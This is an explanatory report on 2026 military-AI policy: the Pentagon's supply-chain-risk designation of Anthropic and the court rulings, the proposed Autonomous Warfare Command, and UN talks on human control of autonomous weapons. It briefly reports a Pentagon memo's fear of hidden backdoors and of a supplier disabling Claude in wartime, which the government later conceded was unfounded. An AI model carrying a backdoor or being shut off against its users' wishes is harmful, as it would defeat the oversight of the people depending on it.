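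### Congress and the defence bill

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. Critics at the hearing warned that targeting could move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The hearing does not appear to have led to a separate bill, but senators had begun work on the subject months earlier. In June, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence authorisation bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), in the Arms Control Association's July issue, reported that a Senate committee had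 approved such rules. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcomed the Senate's steps but thought important gaps remained in the protection of civilians.

A provision approved by a committee becomes law only if both chambers pass the same text. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include strong safeguards in the bill for fiscal year 2027. A statute would be harder to undo than Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite by itself. But its value would depend on the wording, since a clause that only makes a human "ultimately responsible" would let a commander keep approving targets at any speed.

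### How the dispute with Anthropic unfolded

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the main events, most of them undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Neither ban stopped officers from using Claude in the Maven Smart System, where a person approved the strikes.

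In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform. The department demanded that Anthropic drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

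Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

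On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from all commercial activity with the company. The United States attacked Iran the next day.

Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on their draft contract, but they never reached an agreement.

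Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the government more often gives this label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
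| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| Early ruling | Blocked in March 2026 | Left in force in April 2026 |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. She also found that the government had given the company no chance to respond beforehand and had misused a law about sabotage by an adversary. Michael's memo had warned of hidden backdoors and of Anthropic disabling Claude during a war. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind, and the evidence showed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

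The Washington court gave the government more latitude. In April it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military purchases during a war, according to MeriTalk. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of Anthropic could justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In September the same two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. The court found "ample support" for it, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and Anthropic was considering whether to seek further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain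 risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The upheld designation restricts the Pentagon's own use of Claude and contractors' use of it on Pentagon work. Lin's ruling rejected the wider ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. A win on appeal might not bring Claude back to Maven, which has already moved to other companies' models.

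It is less clear what those companies agreed to. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal on the day the talks with Anthropic collapsed. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei, a competitor, dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". Hegseth's January order suggests that OpenAI, Google and xAI all accepted "any lawful use" wording, but contracts with that wording could still include technical safeguards.

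### Should a supplier or the government set the limits?

The Pentagon's strongest argument is about democratic control. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off money, but neither voters nor soldiers choose a company's executives. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, the company had expected the Pentagon to call for permission if it needed an exception to one of the two bans. A commander under attack would hardly have time for that call. If every supplier wrote its own rules, a headquarters using five models might also have to follow five sets of restrictions.

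Anthropic replied that it was not judging military operations. Amodei wrote that the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail. An engine maker may similarly refuse to certify an engine above a certain temperature without claiming authority over air force operations. This argument is stronger for autonomous weapons than for surveillance, where Anthropic also objected on grounds of democratic values. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

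The phrase "all lawful uses" is also a weaker limit than it seems. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons after a senior review, and the Pentagon can waive that review or rewrite the directive. The law of war still applies, but it does not specify how reliable a language model must be before the model selects targets. Anthropic's clause was therefore stricter than American policy, and the Pentagon could not change the clause alone.

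The clause was still a weak safeguard because Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce the ban technically, and had to rely on the Pentagon to keep its word. The department could also replace Claude with a model whose maker asked for fewer restrictions. Elected lawmakers have a better claim than the maker to decide which weapons a country uses, but the maker is well placed to say what its model cannot do reliably. A law requiring independent tests before anyone connects a model to a weapon would use both the lawmakers' authority and the maker's knowledge.

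Trump's June memorandum moved policy in the government's favour. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or disable or materially change it without approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, but can grant waivers of up to a year. A remote off switch would clearly break these rules. It is less clear whether they rule out a contractual ban that the supplier cannot enforce, but Nguyen and Horowitz read the memorandum as aimed at companies that repeatedly limit government use.

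### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth also wants to reorganise how the military buys and uses drones. On 30 September 2026 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would bring scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, and each service would set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

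The Pentagon plans to nominate a commander for its Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October, according to a 30 November memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Creating the command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the start-up money is also uncertain because it depends on a budget bill that may not pass.

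Directive 3000.09 makes the armed services responsible for testing autonomous weapons, training their operators and arranging legal reviews. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", which could include some of those duties, though the command would not by itself replace the directive's senior review. If it took them on, its experts would see problems across many weapons, whereas each service now sees mainly those in its own. But a command with a mission to build drones "rapidly" would also be helping to judge whether they are ready. The Pentagon could reduce that conflict of interest by leaving the final tests to its independent testing office, which already evaluates some autonomous weapons under the directive.

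## The United Nations talks and meaningful human control

American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over weapons. Campaigners and many other governments want "meaningful human control", which means people have enough knowledge, time and power for an attack to count as their decision. Diplomats have argued over such phrases for more than a decade at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. In November 2026 they agreed to keep drafting rules until 2028, but not to negotiate a treaty. The talks leave out most decision-support systems (DSS), including those that officers used in Gaza and Iran.

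### Where the phrase came from

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control, and the group replied that this meant little unless ministers explained what kind of control they had in mind. A person can be in the loop and still have very little control, for example if they press a button whenever a computer prompts them to.

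Advocates have since said that real control would require the person using the weapon to know how it picks targets and what is in the area. That person must also limit where it can attack, for how long and what kinds of target, and be able to step in if something changes. For example, an officer who studies the morning's images of four square kilometres of desert, then sends a drone to attack tanks there for 20 minutes, has a fair idea of what it will hit. If the officer instead sent the same drone over 5,000 square kilometres for a day, they could only guess what it would meet.

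The ability to intervene is the hardest requirement to insist on, since an air defence gun may finish firing before anyone can react. Tight time limits on a weapon's operation can partly replace it, because less changes in 20 minutes than in a day. Article 36 also wanted human control over each individual attack, but the strength of that requirement depends on how an attack is defined. If a commander could count a month-long hunt across a province as a single attack, the whole operation would need only one approval.

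### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted its two conditions from a theory of moral responsibility. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it and to the relevant facts around it, so it should behave differently if there is a good reason not to attack. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to recognise that others can rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

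Patriot failed both conditions on 2 April 2003, when it shot down an American F/A-18 over Iraq. It failed the tracking condition because its crews wanted to stop missiles and spare friendly aircraft, but the software responded to a false target created by interference. Tracing failed because the officer whose order led to the launch did not realise that the units were in automatic mode. The engineers understood the software better, but they could hardly answer for an order they knew nothing about. The same weapon might meet both conditions if a well-trained crew used it to guard a base in airspace closed to friendly aircraft, even though nobody would approve each launch.

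The strike on the school in Minab shows how a DSS can fail even when people approve the target. The officers presumably did not want to bomb a school, but because of the outdated database entry, the system of software, records and staff did not respond to the most important fact, that the target was a school. It is also doubtful that the strike met the tracing condition, which requires people to understand the system's limits, because some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence by itself.

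The test is useful because it distinguishes control from approval, but it would be hard to write into a treaty. It doesn't limit how often a system may fail or specify whose reasons are relevant. If a commander is willing to risk the lives of 20 civilians, software that finds targets to match tracks the commander's reasons very well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean moral reasons, but enemies in a war seldom agree on what those are.

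### The draft rules

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. They first agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and later set up a group of governmental experts open to all parties. In 2023 they told the group to draft, again by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the United Nations (2025). The group was to list what an agreement might contain without deciding whether it would be binding.

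Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group through 30 days of formal meetings and kept revising a draft known as the rolling text. The draft divided weapons into those that states should prohibit and those they should regulate. The December 2025 version, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), would bar states from acquiring autonomous weapons impossible to use lawfully, except a few for training and for developing countermeasures. It would let states use others under conditions that include "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

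On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its final text by consensus. The text defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention. It excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific targets and the timing. In a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch explained that targets are not specific if the system itself chooses among a class of them, so the definition covers a weapon sent to attack any tank it finds. Directive 3000.09 makes much the same distinction.

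According to the text, states should use these weapons under a responsible chain of command and limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the scale of the operation. People should be able to switch the weapon off where feasible. States should also guard against biased data and automation bias, and they cannot transfer responsibility to a machine. However, several stronger provisions were dropped.

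| Provision | In earlier drafts | In the agreed text |
|---|---|---|
| Use without suitable human control | Prohibited in November 2024 | Control and human judgement needed to comply with the law |
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited in July 2026 | No such prohibition |
| Predictability, reliability and traceability | Required in July 2026 | Removed |
| Attacks only on objects that are military by nature | Included in December 2025 | Removed before July 2026 |

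The 2024 wording comes from Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Delegations raised the losses a week after the adoption, at a preparatory meeting. The source for that meeting is an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Brazil regretted the missing references to reliability and predictability. Austria complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. France thought the division into prohibitions and regulations had survived, but Cuba said it was gone.

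Governments also disagree about whether human control is already a legal duty. While revising the draft, the chair moved human control from the part on existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Türkiye accepted the final text on the understanding that "control and human judgement" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. Another delegation argued that states need human control to establish who is legally responsible when a weapon commits a war crime (United Nations transcript), which is much the same concern as tracing. The word "meaningful" had been dropped by then, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed an event about "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

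### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do next. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), describes the final document and the rival proposals.

| Proposal | What the expert group would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
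| Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four others | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 meeting of parties | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | A new protocol | Draft for the 2028 meeting of parties | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | A document whose legal nature is undecided | Report to the 2028 meeting of parties | 10 days a year |

The decision does not contain the word "negotiate". The group must recommend whether the parties should adopt its document as a binding protocol, but it works by consensus, so any state that opposes a protocol can block that recommendation. The conference could not even adopt its own agenda or rules of procedure. The new mandate still goes further than the old one, because the group will now write a full document rather than just a list of its elements. The group next meets on 1 March 2027.

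Before the conference, Travers (2026) asked in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* whether it would be "another missed opportunity". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said afterwards that it had been, but saw the overwhelming support for negotiations as a strong signal.

Counts of that support vary because they measure different things. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's total midway through the conference. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 130 states that have backed a binding instrument at any time since its monitoring began. It also counts 76 that supported negotiating from the drafts of 2025 and 2026, of which 70 are parties to the CCW. On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge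 the parties to begin negotiations. This is the largest figure, but a state could vote yes without wanting the result to be binding.

The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome in November to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel, but the conference's final document does not record who blocked a stronger mandate.

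Supporters of a treaty could also use Article 8 of the CCW, as Panama suggested. It allows a majority of the parties to have a conference convened to consider a new protocol. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had also advised states to consider a formal proposal if they could not agree on a mandate. A majority is 65 of the 128 parties, and 70 already want negotiations. But some of those 70 may not want to force a conference on the major military powers, which could refuse to join any resulting protocol.

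### The case for a treaty now

The ICRC is most worried about weapons that attack people. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law. Soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight are no longer lawful targets, but a weapon that cannot recognise this would attack them anyway. The ICRC also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons. It therefore wants a ban on any autonomous weapon that a person's presence can trigger.

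The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be full of commuters by the time the weapon arrives. A tank's military nature does not depend on its current use. The limit would prevent errors caused by such changes in use, but software could still mistake a tractor for a tank.

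Supporters also argue that delay is dangerous. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that inaction would leave civilians dangerously exposed to fast-moving technology. In September, Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged the expert group to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it, arguing that anything less would undo 12 years of progress. Austria wants common rules before each country settles on its own reading of the law. In 1995, the CCW's parties banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them, and 111 states have joined that protocol. But giving up blinding lasers was easier for armies than giving up AI-guided drones would now be for Ukraine or Russia.

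Singapore, which hopes for binding rules eventually, said a premature treaty would have little effect if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines is evidence for both sides. The United States, Russia and China never joined, yet the treaty made mines much less acceptable and led many countries to destroy their stocks. But in 2025, five European members that border Russia decided to leave because they feared an invasion. A treaty among willing states could change what most countries buy, but its members may want to leave when they feel threatened.

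### The case for existing law

The United States, Russia and India oppose opening treaty negotiations now, but for different reasons. In its paper for the conference, the United States argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It preferred a non-binding document because states could apply one immediately, without ratifying it, and revise it as technology changed. The point about revision is a serious one, since a treaty written around today's drones could be hard to amend. At the September meeting, the American delegation also wanted governments to share how they apply international humanitarian law (IHL) to these weapons.

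Russia said that international humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing reason for preventive bans. It accepts that people must control such weapons, but wants each state to decide how. Under that approach, Russia alone would judge whether it had enough control over the drone that apparently picked its own target in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people.

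India is less opposed to an eventual agreement. It wants the expert group to have more time, and fears that hasty rules would stigmatise new technology and hold back legitimate research and peaceful uses. It has also pointed out that states face different security conditions.

All three positions leave much of the checking to governments. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol, after which the group Article 36 is named, requires member states to review new weapons before using them. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. Such reviews can stop a bad weapon early, but few states are known to carry them out systematically, and they rarely publish the results. The law also does not specify how predictable a weapon must be, a gap that the provisions cut in September would have started to fill.

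### Could autonomous weapons spare civilians?

The United States and Russia both argue that autonomy can reduce harm to civilians. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the fullest case for this view. A soldier who sees someone reach into a bag may shoot out of fear, but a robot has no life to lose and can wait until it detects a weapon. It also feels no anger after a friend's death. If software could tell fighters from civilians better than frightened or exhausted soldiers do, banning it would lead to avoidable deaths.

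The evidence for this is still thin. AI guidance seems to make Ukrainian drones miss less often, but their pilots choose the targets, so the gain comes from better aim, not from software target selection. How long a robot holds fire also depends on its orders. Commanders who want faster results can set it to fire at a lower certainty threshold, much as Israeli officers reportedly lowered the threshold for Lavender's scores.

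### The dignity argument

Some opponents would reject these weapons even if they made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, software treats the victim as an object even when the killing is lawful, because it only matches a pattern. It cannot recognise the target as another human being and decide to spare them, as a person can. This objection is separate from the responsibility gap, which concerns who answers for the death.

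Critics reply that war offers little dignity anyway. An artillery shell cannot recognise anyone's humanity, and its crew may never learn whom it killed. Defenders of the dignity argument answer that gunners at least choose to fire at particular people, but this is often untrue when they fire at a map square. Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill three civilians in a village and an autonomous weapon would wrongly kill two. Anyone who still prefers the soldiers has to justify the extra death on the grounds that a person made the decision, while anyone who prefers the weapon has to accept that nobody decided to kill the two who died.

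The dignity argument supports the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but it gives no reason to ban a gun that only shoots down missiles. It also raises an objection to some decision support systems. If dignity requires somebody to think about the person they are about to kill, an officer who spends 20 seconds checking that the target is a man has barely met the requirement.

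### Checking compliance

Even a good rule on human control may be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may run different software, which a technician can change in minutes. A government could demonstrate a drone that waits for human approval and then remove that step when war begins. Wreckage sometimes shows how a drone worked, as when experts examined the code on the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia, but it is available only after an attack.

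In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who supported a ban on autonomous weapons, proposed that armed forces keep a sealed record of every attack, including what the operator saw and did. The armed forces would send an international body a short code calculated from each record. The code would not reveal the record's contents, but any later change to the record would produce a different code. If investigators questioned an attack, the government would have to produce the original record. This could expose tampering, but a government could still leave an attack out or refuse to hand over the record.

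Governments are unlikely to accept much more than this. Türkiye has already insisted that the September text not require states to share source code or training data. Laws of war often have no inspectors, though, and the blinding-laser protocol is one example. Because verification is difficult, bans on visible conduct, such as attacks on people by unsupervised weapons, look more practical than rules about how well an operator thinks.

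### Rules for software that only advises

Most decision-support systems (DSS) fall outside the UN talks because they cannot "engage" a target. Maven recommends a building as a target, an officer approves it, and a missile flies to the chosen coordinates. Nothing in that chain meets the September definition. If engineers connected Maven directly to a launcher and removed the approval step, the combined system probably would meet it. The text's measures against automation bias would suit an officer reviewing hundreds of recommendations, but they apply only to autonomous weapons.

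The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is broader than the UN talks because it covers decision support systems (DSS) as well as weapons. The United States launched it in February 2023 and issued a final version that November. It asks states to test military AI rigorously for its intended uses, make their methods open to audit, and have senior officials oversee the applications with the gravest consequences. It also asks them to train users to understand a system's limits and avoid automation bias. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. The declaration has no legal force, and nobody checks whether the states that endorsed it comply.

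The Netherlands and South Korea started the other initiative, a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, backed a general call to action. Israel attended but did not sign. The second summit, in Seoul in 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action" that calls for appropriate human involvement in military AI, including human judgement and control over the use of force. China did not endorse it. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed the declaration. The United States and China did not sign.

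The UN has also begun separate discussions on military uses of AI in general. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes them as a new forum for international norms. These discussions could address DSS without first deciding whether DSS count as weapons.
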